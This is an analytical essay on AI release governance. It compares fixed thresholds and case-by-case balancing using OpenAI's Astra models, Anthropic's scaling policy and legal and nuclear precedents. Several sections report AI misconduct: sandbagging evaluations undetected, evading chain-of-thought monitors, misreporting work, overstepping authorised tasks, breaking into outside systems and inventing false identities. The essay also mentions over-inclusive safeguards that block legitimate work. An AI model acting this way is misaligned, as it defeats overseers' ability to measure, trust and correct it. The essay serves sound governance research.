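
OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. It continued with smaller training runs and evaluations. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra had reached the Critical level. In expert-led tests, the model had broken out of a well-defended browser and taken full control of a well-defended operating system. The same announcement said that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release, so OpenAI never said publicly that it had a Critical model without adequate safeguards.

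The release came two days later. The public version had extra monitoring. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, it refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. OpenAI initially gave the most advanced cyber abilities only to a small group of testers. OpenAI admitted that the safeguards were themselves over-inclusive. They could interrupt legitimate work unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

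Whether OpenAI followed its own rule depends on what "specified" means. On a generous reading, OpenAI did roughly what the framework asked for when it set out stronger controls in August, tested them, and then released the model. On a stricter reading, the company should have stopped all development of Astra until it had written a Critical standard that others could check the safeguards against. Not For Private Gain takes the stricter view, criticizing OpenAI for designating the model without updating the framework and calling the measures "improvised at the moment of need".

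The criticism of the missing standard seems fair, because a developer that writes the conditions for restarting while a finished model waits is under the pressure that a commitment is meant to resist. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, so the company seems to have accepted that the old one was not enough.

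The threshold still slowed OpenAI down somewhat, though it didn't settle how long the company had to wait. OpenAI attributed its strictest security requirements to the possibility that Astra was Critical, and those requirements kept much of the work on hold. The two-week pause is weaker evidence of the threshold's effect, because it came after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI might have paused without any threshold.

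### Anthropic's abandoned pledge to pause

Anthropic removed its rule on pausing training before reaching the limits that worried it most. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. The original version said that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if a model's abilities outran the safeguards, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped the pledge.

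According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the new policy kept Anthropic's existing safeguards but turned some of the stronger future ones, such as security against theft by foreign governments, into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, along with a list of nonbinding safety goals. If it decides to go ahead partly because other companies' models already pose similar risks, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

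Anthropic's main reason was competition. If it paused while less careful companies continued, it could lose its place at the frontier and its ability to do useful safety research, and the world might be no safer. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, gave more reasons in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well cross the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect the models from state-backed thieves by then without halting development, potentially for years, or slowing it almost as much.

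He also doubted that a pause would persuade anyone else to stop. In May 2025 Anthropic strengthened its safeguards because it could no longer make a good case that a model's biological risks were low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that they were high. Anthropic's announcement, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls this a "zone of ambiguity". A rule that requires a pause whenever a developer cannot show that the risk is low may apply for a long time before governments or rivals see any reason to act.

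Karnofsky's most interesting reason is that the pledge could bias Anthropic's assessments of its models. If the company declared that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds, its own policy would require a very costly pause. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He does not think this pressure led the company to make unreasonable decisions, but outsiders have only his word for that.

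Karnofsky also credits the old policy with some successes. Researchers developed stronger filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons largely because the policy put pressure on the company. Teams with other priorities had to build the filters into Anthropic's products, keep them cheap to run, and deal with annoyed customers. He doubts the company would have managed this without a very similar policy. He concludes that such targets work best when they are ambitious but achievable. He says the policy also drew attention to protecting model weights, perhaps away from more ordinary security work.

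In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi replied that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments", but he approved of it admitting the change openly rather than quietly breaking the promise later. Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They argue that a pause would have been a believable warning to others because it was costly, while a report that admits to high risk and then justifies release will attract less attention. They also worry that other companies might copy the weaker promises and leave out the reports. If no company can safely slow down alone, they argue, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

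They nevertheless came to view the new policy more favourably. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and the old pledge had an escape clause. From the second version on, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival was passing the same threshold without equivalent ones. Such an exception weakens a limit most when competition is intense. OpenAI's framework has a similar clause, which requires the company to announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and judge that it is not meaningfully adding to the overall risk.

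Much of the disagreement depends on whether a pause by one company would make the world safer. Karnofsky believes it would not, in which case the pledge committed Anthropic to a serious mistake. But if a pause might help, Anthropic gave up its commitment as the time to use it approached. Later events give some support to both sides. In November 2026 Anthropic postponed pre-training for six weeks though no pledge required it to, so dropping the rule did not end all restraint. The delay also shows that a leading company can slow down a little on its own, though six weeks is far less than the old policy might have required.

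Either way, Anthropic could change the policy on its own. A pledge that its author can withdraw is useful as a statement of intent and can push staff to prepare, as the filters show, but it offers much less protection against the author changing its mind.

### How thresholds go out of date

A threshold for AI is a proxy, something measurable that stands in for the danger people care about. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* gives several examples of laws whose proxies failed. In 1992 the US Congress passed a law on home recording that required makers of digital recorders to pay royalties. Congress expected digital tape to become common and excluded music stored on computer hard drives from the law's definition of a recording. Portable music players later copied music from hard drives, and a court held that the law did not cover them, though it acknowledged that this reading would "effectively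 eviscerate the Act".

The amount of computing used in training is the main proxy in AI law. Regulators can check it fairly cheaply, but it goes out of date as algorithms improve. Suppose that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given ability every year. A model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today, the figure in the EU's AI Act, would take a quarter of that in two years, and its developer would fall below the line with an equally dangerous model. At the same time, cheaper chips would push more harmless models above the line. To track a fixed level of danger the threshold has to fall, and to cover only the leading developers it has to rise. Lawmakers therefore need to say which of the two they want. (California's SB 53 sets its line at 10²⁶ operations, ten times higher than Europe's.)

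A developer can also stay under a limit on training by giving a model new abilities in other ways. It could train a small model on a large one's answers, or let a model use more computing power on each question after training. OpenAI noted in 2025 that advances in reasoning could unlock new abilities with less training than before. Some developers would use these methods simply because they are cheaper, so a drop in training is not itself a sign of bad faith.

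Governments have exploited the wording of limits too. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned placing nuclear weapons in orbit. The Soviet Union developed a missile that came down before completing an orbit, which the treaty did not prohibit. In 1979, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a ban that covered such missiles.

Capability thresholds track danger more directly, but the tests behind them become less useful over time. Astra scored 100% on a public test of whether models can exploit known software flaws. OpenAI suspected that material from the test had got into the training data, so it built a new test from 20 flaws made public more recently. Once a model gets a perfect score, the test also can't show whether the next model is more dangerous. Other tests take too long. Anthropic says that more powerful models were available by the time it finished its laboratory trial on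 biological risk.

### How discretion moves into measurement

A limit of 50% still leaves room for judgement, because somebody has to produce the score. Suppose the cyber test in the invented case has 200 tasks. A model that would solve half of all such tasks in the long run would still score 48% or lower about three times in ten, by chance. The developer also has to decide how many attempts the model gets and which tools it can use. The model may score 48% with one attempt per task and 58% with five. If the rule doesn't settle these points, the people running the test can decide the outcome without appearing to break it.

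OpenAI's framework deals with this openly by treating scores as evidence. It calls for tests with the strongest settings and tools available, and it regards any single result as a lower bound on what a model can do. The Safety Advisory Group then uses "holistic judgment" to decide whether the model has crossed a threshold. This is sensible because the group can act on a score of 48% if other evidence looks worrying, but it makes the limit much less of a bright line than it appears. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, so its appointees still exercise the judgement that the rule was supposed to constrain, only earlier, when they decide whether a model has crossed the threshold.

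Some thresholds are hard to measure, even for a company acting in good faith. OpenAI lists two signs that a model has a Critical ability to improve AI. One is that the model makes progress five times faster than in 2024 for several months. By the time OpenAI could confirm this, the period it wanted to prepare for would be well under way. The other sign, an AI research scientist better than any human, could appear earlier but takes more judgement to identify.

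Developers can also redefine a threshold. Anthropic once had a threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. That threshold required Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. According to Williams and Freund, version 3.0 of the policy removed it and kept only a more demanding one, for a model that could compress two years of earlier AI progress into one. There may have been good reasons for the change, but it allowed a model to become considerably more capable before the policy required anything new.

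The model itself may distort the measurement. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra, when testers pushed it to evade monitoring, could deliberately do badly on evaluations without the monitors noticing. OpenAI found no general tendency to disobey, and Astra broke security restrictions less often than its predecessor. But a capability threshold assumes that the test shows what the model can do, which becomes a weaker assumption as models improve. Under OpenAI's framework, testers should overcome deliberate underperformance or use a cautious upper estimate of ability. In the invented case, an upper estimate of 55% would put the model over the limit, so the choice of estimate would decide whether the developer had to wait.

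An outside body could reduce this discretion by fixing the test conditions before it sees any scores. It could also run the tests itself, or require developers to report every run so they cannot report only the lowest score. These steps would do little about a model that hides its abilities, but they would make it harder for a developer to get the result it wants.

To keep proxies from failing, *The Governance Misspecification Problem* recommends using as few as possible, reviewing them often, and stating a rule's purpose in its text. But frequent review can weaken commitment, because a body that can quickly correct an outdated limit can also quickly relax an inconvenient one. The body could instead make limits easy to tighten and hard to loosen. For example, the developer in the invented case might be free to lower its limit from 50% to 45% overnight but need an outside body's consent to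 raise it to 55%. That would protect against some of the pressure to release, but it would also make a badly chosen limit harder to remove, which was Karnofsky's complaint about the pledge.

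## When does case-by-case balancing work, and when does it fail?

A body that balances case by case can consider how likely a model is to help attackers, not only whether its score is over a limit, and it can order a shorter delay or a partial release. It tends to decide well when it has few decisions to make, can trust its estimates, and has no stake in the outcome. A developer deciding whether to release its own model seldom meets the last condition, which is why some companies have tried to commit themselves in advance.

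### The expected-cost test

One method compares the cost of a delay with the harm it would prevent on average. The delay is worthwhile if

r × p × H > D

where p is the probability of the harm, H is its cost, r is the share of the risk that the delay removes, and D is the cost of the delay. The body first estimates p for a release today. It then puts H and D into the same units, works out how much of the risk the extra safety work would remove, and compares the two sides. The turning point, above which waiting is better, is p = D ÷ (r × H).

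In the invented case, where H is 100 and D is 1, this gives the turning points found earlier: 1% if the delay removes all the risk (r = 1) and 2% if it removes half (r = 0.5). With r = 1, the choice of estimate within the experts' range of 0.5% to 2% decides the outcome. Even the way of averaging matters. The ordinary average of 0.5% and 2% is 1.25%, which favours the delay. Forecasters often prefer the geometric mean when estimates differ by a large factor, and here that is exactly 1%, a tie. (If the two figures are equally likely to be right, the body should use the ordinary average, because expected harm is itself an average.)

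The same arithmetic can set the length of a delay. Suppose the first 30 days of work would remove 80% of the risk and the next 30 days would remove the rest. At a probability of 1.25%, the first 30 days avert 1 unit of harm and the next 30 avert a quarter of a unit, while each 30 days of delay loses half a unit of benefit. The body should therefore order a 30-day delay, which a fixed rule could require only if its author had foreseen the case.

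Case-by-case balancing can also show when more evidence is worth waiting for. Suppose the true probability of harm is equally likely to be 0.5% or 2%, and a test would reveal which. Without the test, the best choice is to delay, for a loss of 1 unit. With the test, the developer would release if the probability was 0.5%, for an expected harm of 0.5 units, and delay if it was 2%, for a loss of 1 unit. The average loss is 0.75 units, so the test is worth 0.25 units, or 15 days of delay. The developer should wait a week for the test, but not a month.

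### The proportionality test

Judges face a similar problem when a government restricts someone's rights for the benefit of the public. German courts developed a proportionality test for such cases, and many constitutional and human rights courts now use some version of it. If a regulator ordered the 60-day delay and the developer challenged it, a court applying this test would take four steps.

1. It asks whether the order has a legitimate aim. Preventing cyberattacks is one, and shielding a rival from competition is not.
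2. It asks whether the order is suitable, meaning that the delay would reduce the risk at all.
3. It asks whether the order is necessary, or whether some lighter measure would work just as well.
4. It asks whether the benefit to the public justifies the burden on the developer and its customers.

A court can strike down a bad order in the first three steps without comparing security with the benefits of AI. The third step is often the most useful because it forces officials to consider alternatives, but few alternatives work just as well as the order. Suppose the developer offers to supply the model only to vetted customers for 60 days, which would remove 90% of the risk and lose 0.3 units of benefit. At a probability of 1.25%, the remaining risk adds an expected loss of 0.125 units, for a total of 0.425, compared with 1 unit for a full delay. A court that applied the third step strictly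 would still let the full delay pass, because the alternative leaves some risk. It would then have to weigh the difference in the fourth step.

Robert Alexy, a German legal philosopher, expressed the fourth step as a formula in *On Balancing and Subsumption* (2003):

W = (I₁ × A₁ × R₁) ÷ (I₂ × A₂ × R₂)

Here the first principle is the freedom to release and use the model, and the second is the public's security. I is how seriously a decision would interfere with each principle, graded 1 for light, 2 for moderate and 4 for serious. A is each principle's general importance. R is the reliability of the evidence, graded 1 for certain, ½ for plausible and ¼ for not evidently false. If W is above 1, freedom outweighs security and the developer may release the model, but if W is below 1, the delay stands.

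Suppose the judges give the two principles equal general importance, so that A cancels out. They rate the delay as a moderate interference with freedom (2) and its effects as certain (1). They rate a cyberattack as a serious interference with security (4) and the evidence for it as plausible (½). Then W = (2 × 1) ÷ (4 × ½) = 1, a tie, which in Alexy's view leaves the legislature free to decide either way. A judge who rated the delay as a light interference (1) would get ½ and uphold the delay, while one who rated the evidence of an attack at ¼ would get 2 and allow the release.

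The formula is a poor guide to how much a small chance of disaster should count. R measures how good the evidence is, so a very reliable estimate that an attack has a 1% chance would get the full grade of 1, as if the attack were certain. The judges could grade the interference as light because the attack is unlikely, but that divides its weight by only four, while the expected-cost test divides it by 100. Alexy offered the numbers mainly to show the structure of a legal argument, and they do this well because they make it obvious which grade two judges disagree about.

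### Objections to weighing

Some critics argue that the two sides of the balance have no common measure. Justice Antonin Scalia complained in a 1988 US Supreme Court case that balancing can be like judging "whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy". This objection is strongest in close cases, where the result depends on an exchange rate between the two losses that nobody can defend in detail. In other cases, people can often tell that one loss is far worse without being able to say by how much, even when the losses seem as different as a cyberattack on hospitals and two months without a better coding assistant. They already compare unlike things whenever they choose a job or a treatment. A bright-line rule also requires such a comparison, because whoever set the limit at 50% had to decide how much risk was worth the benefits.

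Balancing can also produce false precision in close cases. In the invented case, the widest ranges used so far are 0.5% to 2% for p, 40 to 250 units for H, and 0.5 to 1 for r. With these ranges, a delay could avert anywhere from 0.1 to 5 units of harm, a fifty-fold range that includes the 1-unit loss from delay. A body that reported only a figure of 1.25 would present a judgement as if it were a measurement. It could instead publish the ranges and say which inputs would reverse its decision, so that critics could focus on those inputs.

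Rare catastrophes cause the most serious trouble for case-by-case balancing. The figure of 100 units of harm for a serious misuse is an average. Suppose 99 attacks in 100 would each do 50 units of harm and the remaining one would do 5,050. The average is still 100, but about half of it comes from a kind of attack that nobody has seen. Experts who leave that attack out will put H at 50, and the turning point will rise from 1% to 2%. Experts who include it will find little evidence about its size or frequency. The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 2009 that if the probability of extreme climate outcomes does not fall fast enough as they get worse, the expected loss has no upper limit and ordinary cost-benefit analysis fails. William Nordhaus, another economist, replied that this holds only under strong assumptions about the worst outcomes and how much people would pay to avoid them. On either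 view, an oversight body should not base a decision on the average alone when most of that average comes from a disaster it can barely estimate.

The outcomes of balancing are also hard to predict, because two panels may treat similar models differently. This is a problem for developers who want to know what will be approved when they plan next year's models. Publishing the reasons for each decision helps, since later panels can follow them as courts follow precedents. But frontier models differ greatly, and a body that sees only a few each year will build up precedents slowly.

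Finally, weighing gives an advantage to whoever has the information. In most disputes the developer knows best what it would lose from a delay and runs most of the tests used to estimate p. In the invented case, if the developer persuaded the body that the loss from delay would be 1.5 units instead of 1, the turning point would rise to 1.5%, above the average estimate of 1.25%, and the body would allow the release. An outside tester could check p, and an accountant could check some of D. The burden of proof also determines who loses when the numbers remain in doubt.

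### Fifty small risks

A body that considers each case separately can approve a large total risk in small pieces. Suppose it approves 50 releases, each with an independent 1% chance of serious harm. The chance that none of them causes serious harm is 0.99^50, or about 61%, so the chance that at least one does is about 39%.

The expected-cost test can still work across a series of releases, because the gains add up along with the risks. At the break-even point, each release gains 1 unit and has an expected harm of 1 unit, so 50 releases gain 50 units and have an expected harm of 50. The totals no longer balance if a second disaster would do more damage than the first, because the first used up the reserves needed to recover, or if a single disaster could be bad enough to end the series and the benefits of all later releases. The public may also reject a 39% chance of a serious attack across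 the series, even if it would have accepted each 1% risk.

An oversight body could set a limit on total risk in advance and divide it among releases. To keep the chance of any serious harm over 50 releases below 10%, it would have to hold each one to about 0.21%. Someone also has to track the total risk across the industry. If five developers each approve ten releases that each carry a 1% risk, each developer's own models have a total risk below 10%, but the public faces a risk of 39%.

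Real releases are not independent. Several models may rely on the same kind of filter, and one flaw in it could expose them all. This dependence lowers the chance of at least one disaster below 39% but makes several at once more likely. Developers' risk estimates may also be wrong in the same direction. If every developer estimates its risk at 1% when it is really 2%, the chance of at least one disaster is about 64%.

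### The bird-flu papers

A clear example of a safety board changing its mind comes from biology. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few hundred people known to have caught it, but it hardly ever spread between people. When the teams submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*, the US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises on research that others could misuse, whether the journals should publish them.

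In December 2011 the government announced that the board had unanimously advised the journals to publish the general findings but leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. The board could only advise, but the journals held the papers back while the argument continued. In January the researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause on such experiments, which ended up lasting a year.

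The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012 to consider revised versions of both papers. This time it voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's in full, and by 12 to 6 to support publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's. It gave several reasons. The revised papers did not appear to contain information that would immediately enable dangerous misuse. New evidence suggested that knowing the mutations could help health officials watch for dangerous strains in nature. Countries also needed to share information freely to prepare for a pandemic. Fouchier had clarified that ferrets that caught his virus through the air did not die of it, which many readers of the first version had not understood. Officials had found no workable way to send the missing details only to the scientists who needed them.

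Under the expected-cost test, the board had lowered its estimate of the harm and raised its estimate of the damage secrecy would do. Under proportionality, the lighter measure it first chose had turned out not to exist. These are good reasons to change a decision, and the board could do so because its first decision was reversible. If it had recommended publication in December, nobody could have withdrawn the papers when it changed its mind in March.

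The vote on Fouchier's paper also shows the limits of weighing. Eighteen members had heard the same evidence, and six still disagreed with the result. One of the six, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, complained afterwards that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers to produce that outcome, and that the board had heard from people with an interest in the work and from too few disinterested experts. If he was right, the reversal was due partly to new facts and partly to who presented them.

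### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is a rare case of a developer publicly describing such a choice as a trade-off. The company had planned to launch the model in October 2026 but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in the model's predecessor. In some tests, the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back for instructions.

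Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the same model had improved at avoiding what OpenAI calls "model laziness", which means stopping before a task is complete. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. The two aims conflict because a refused password and a broken link can both look like obstacles to an agent trying to finish a task, but it should work around only the broken link.

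OpenAI published the kinds of behaviour that worried it and the benefit that counted in the model's favour. The accounts of the decision do not give the score the model needed, how far it fell short, or how much extra diligence would have excused a given amount of overreach. They also leave the method unclear. Jain said "there's a trade-off" for safety and alignment, which suggests balancing, but also that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", which suggests a fixed limit.

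The difference became important seven weeks later, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). OpenAI had plenty of figures for the benefits. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it claimed that the model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. The safety results were mixed. According to system card passages quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work.

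Inaccurate reporting was one of the two reasons OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1. The newer model may have reported much more accurately than GPT-6.1 but slightly less accurately than GPT-6, in which case releasing it was consistent with the earlier decision. OpenAI may also have lowered its standard, or kept the same method and found that larger benefits now outweighed the inaccuracy. Someone who knew the standard could tell which explanation is right. The September decision is good evidence that OpenAI will give up a launch over safety, but without a known standard, nobody can use it as a precedent to predict the next decision.

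### GPT-6 Astra and reduced monitorability

Earlier that month OpenAI had made the opposite choice about a different fault. It released GPT-6 Astra despite a "substantial decrease" in the monitorability of the model's chain of thought, which it acknowledged in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A chain of thought is the reasoning that OpenAI's models write out before they answer, and other models read it for signs of misbehaviour. Monitorability is how well such checks can reveal what a model is doing. Chains of thought were among the few sources that let investigators reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face, according to Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*.

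Much of the decrease came from Astra writing less. Its chains of thought were shorter and more often empty, and they often left out the evidence a monitor would need. Astra was also better at controlling what it wrote. OpenAI gave models problems to solve and told them how to write their reasoning, for example in alternating capital and small letters. For reasoning of moderate length (750 to 1,250 tokens, or word fragments), Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When it was told not to reason about one question at all, Astra described a sunlit desk and a coffee mug and then gave the right answer.

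OpenAI said it was confident in releasing Astra because its tests found the model more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect security and safety restrictions. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks, its monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 of Sol's. OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking nearby systems. It reported that Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs and Astra in none.

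OpenAI in effect accepted a model that was harder to monitor because it seemed to need less monitoring. That trade can be sound, but the evidence that a model needs less monitoring depends partly on how well it can be monitored. If a model's reasoning reveals less, testers have more trouble telling whether it behaved well because it respects the rules or because it recognised a test. Outside testers had this problem with Astra. Apollo Research, which had three days for testing, found that Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be under evaluation in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at the highest. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence either way.

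The UK's AI Security Institute got less reassuring results in simulated hacking challenges. When the instructions did not say whether internet access was allowed, Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs, sometimes inventing false identities to win developers' trust. When the instructions ruled it out more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500. Astra often suspected that the environment was simulated, so it might act differently in a real one. A body estimating p for this model could start from OpenAI's zero or the institute's 12%, depending on which test it thought was closer to real use. Although Astra halved the rate of serious flags in OpenAI's replay, a million similar tasks would still produce about 630 of them.

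OpenAI also had reassuring evidence. Monitors that could see Astra's actions caught far more sabotage than monitors that read only its reasoning, and in one experiment a sensitive monitor with access to everything missed almost none. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complicated reasoning inside innocent-looking text. These results make the release easier to defend, at least for harmful acts that leave visible traces. They help less with deliberately poor work, which looks like honest mistakes.

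OpenAI justified Astra's release by comparing it with the previous model. A court applying the necessity step of the proportionality test would have looked for a lighter measure, so it would have compared Astra with a slower version that had to reason at greater length. OpenAI found that most of the lost monitorability returned when Astra reasoned this way. Customers might have got most of the benefit from that version, though it would have used more computing power.

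Outside critics worried more about the model's design. OpenAI used recurrent depth for part of Astra's network, which means the model passes information through the same layers several times without writing anything down. Kahn reports that studies have found such models can match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the reports were true, OpenAI seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. Others worried less about Astra than about rivals copying the method and taking it further.

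Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company had limited the method so that the model's reasoning stayed legible. OpenAI was also "quite confident" that the design did not explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning. This reply addresses only part of the problem. In November, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) reported in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that some design changes do help models solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase models' control over what they write. They expect models to become harder to monitor as they grow more capable. If so, OpenAI will face the same trade-off with each new model, and a series of small losses could add up as the 50 small risks do.

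Some OpenAI staff wanted a limit. Tomek Korbak, who was still at the company in September, wrote that he was "deeply worried" by the trend and that chain-of-thought monitoring had no good substitute. His colleague Micah Carroll called for developers to agree on shared bounds to avoid a race to the bottom, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. In the system card, OpenAI promised not to accept further losses "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour would carry over to new situations, but it didn't give a figure for the limit or say what evidence would count. GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, according to system card passages quoted by thezvi. OpenAI presumably judged that the new model was still within the limit or that other evidence made up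 for the loss, but nobody can check either judgement without a figure for the limit.

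## How can fixed limits and judgement be combined?

OpenAI has promised to accept no further loss of monitorability "beyond a limit", which allows judgement up to that limit but not past it. Regulators of factories, nuclear plants and medicines have combined limits with judgement in similar ways for decades, and have usually published at least part of the limit.

### Four combinations

A body can set a hard limit and weigh harms against benefits below it. In the invented case, it would forbid release above a score of 50% and consider whether the 60-day delay was justified for the model that scored 48%. American radiation rules have long worked this way. Dose limits cap exposure, and below the cap operators must keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", or ALARA (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*). People may stop weighing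 harms and benefits once they are under the limit, so that the maximum becomes the normal level, and a developer in a hurry could treat a score of 48% as permission to release.

A threshold can also trigger a review instead of a ban. At 50% the developer would have to bring in outside testers, but it might still release the model. The body can set such a threshold low, because a false alarm leads only to a needless review. If a review loses 0.05 units of benefit and a needless 60-day delay loses 1, then 20 needless reviews lose as much as one needless delay. But reviewers who have approved a dozen models in a row may come to see the next review as a formality. The body could get some warning of this by counting how often a review changes anything.

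Under a presumption with an override, the limit applies unless a named authority decides otherwise and publishes its reasons. The override deals with the silly results that fixed limits sometimes give, but overrides can become routine. In 1985, after finding damage to the seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets, NASA placed a constraint on further launches. A manager waived it for every later flight, including Challenger's last in January 1986, when a seal failed and seven astronauts died. The official inquiry found that the most senior people who approved the launch had not known about the waivers.

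The last combination develops over time. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommended that governments begin with broad principles, such as a duty to make frontier models safe and secure, and write more specific rules as they learn. Some requirements could be specific from the start. Regulators and third parties would closely monitor how developers applied the principles, and governments would urgently build their own expertise.

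Schuett and colleagues base their argument on seven assumptions, and they accept that anyone who rejects these may reasonably want more rules sooner. They assume that the risks are poorly understood and changing quickly, and that many safety practices are new. They also assume that developers are best placed to improve those practices, but that developers' incentives differ from the public's. They think regulators lack expertise and information but can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. The last assumption is that developers can cope with the uncertainty.

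The plan is most vulnerable in its early years, when a regulator with little expertise has to supervise companies closely under vague principles. If the regulator never gains expertise, the principles may stay vague or turn into fixed rules that match what companies already do. Company policies have not reliably become firmer with experience either, since Anthropic turned some of its commitments into recommendations in 2026. But some requirements can be made specific sooner than others. After the agent escapes of 2026, regulators probably know enough to write specific rules on network access during cyber tests, but they know much less about measuring deception.

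### Britain's three regions of risk

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, published the first version of its tolerability framework in February 1988. HSE was responding to Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station and wanted the public to know how officials judged nuclear risks. In 2001, HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* extended the framework beyond the nuclear industry. It divides risks into three regions according to a person's chance of being killed in a year.

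| Region | Worker's annual risk of death | Annual risk of death for a member of the public | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | Reduce the risk or stop, except in exceptional circumstances |
| Tolerable | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million | Reduce the risk unless the cost is grossly disproportionate |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million | Keep up ordinary precautions |

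The figures are guidelines, but the legal duty is to reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable. The courts defined that phrase in 1949, in a case about a miner's death. An employer may refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly out of proportion to the risk it would remove.

Suppose 20 workers each face a 1 in 10,000 annual risk of death, and a new guard would halve it for ten years. The guard would avert 0.01 deaths on average. If society values preventing a death at £2 million, ordinary balancing would justify spending up to £20,000. If a cost is "grossly disproportionate" only when it exceeds three times the benefit, the employer must spend up to £60,000. HSE has no fixed formula for the multiple. Evidence at the Sizewell inquiry suggested about three for workers, and between two and ten for the public, with the higher figures for higher risks.

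The upper limit is rarely the deciding factor. About 1 in 250,000 British workers die in workplace accidents each year, far below the limit, so most important decisions depend on judgement in the middle region. That judgement can shift with public feeling. In the mid-1990s the government accepted that fitting automatic train protection across the railways would cost too much, at roughly £14 million per life saved. In 1999 a collision at Ladbroke Grove, which such a system would have prevented, killed 31 people. An inquiry then backed further train protection, although the cost was not justified by the usual value placed on a life.

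There is little systematic evidence on whether inspectors make consistent decisions. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, four consultants who advise industry, criticised the use of risk targets in their paper *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*. However, the framework is still central to decisions at the ONR, Britain's separate nuclear regulator.

### "Adequate protection" at American nuclear plants

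The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must secure "adequate protection" of the public whatever the cost. It may also require further improvements, and it may weigh cost when deciding on those. The leading statement of this scheme is *Union of Concerned Scientists, et al., Petitioners v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987), in which the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled on when the NRC could order changes to plants it had already licensed.

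Suppose a modification costs $1 million and spares 100 people one rem (a unit of radiation dose) each. At the NRC's example value of $5,200 per person-rem, the benefit is $520,000. The modification would fail as a further improvement because it costs more than that, but the plant would still have to pay for it if the commission decided that adequate protection required it. The outcome therefore depends heavily on which standard applies, and the NRC has never reduced "adequate protection" to a single number. The court noted that adequate protection is not absolute protection.

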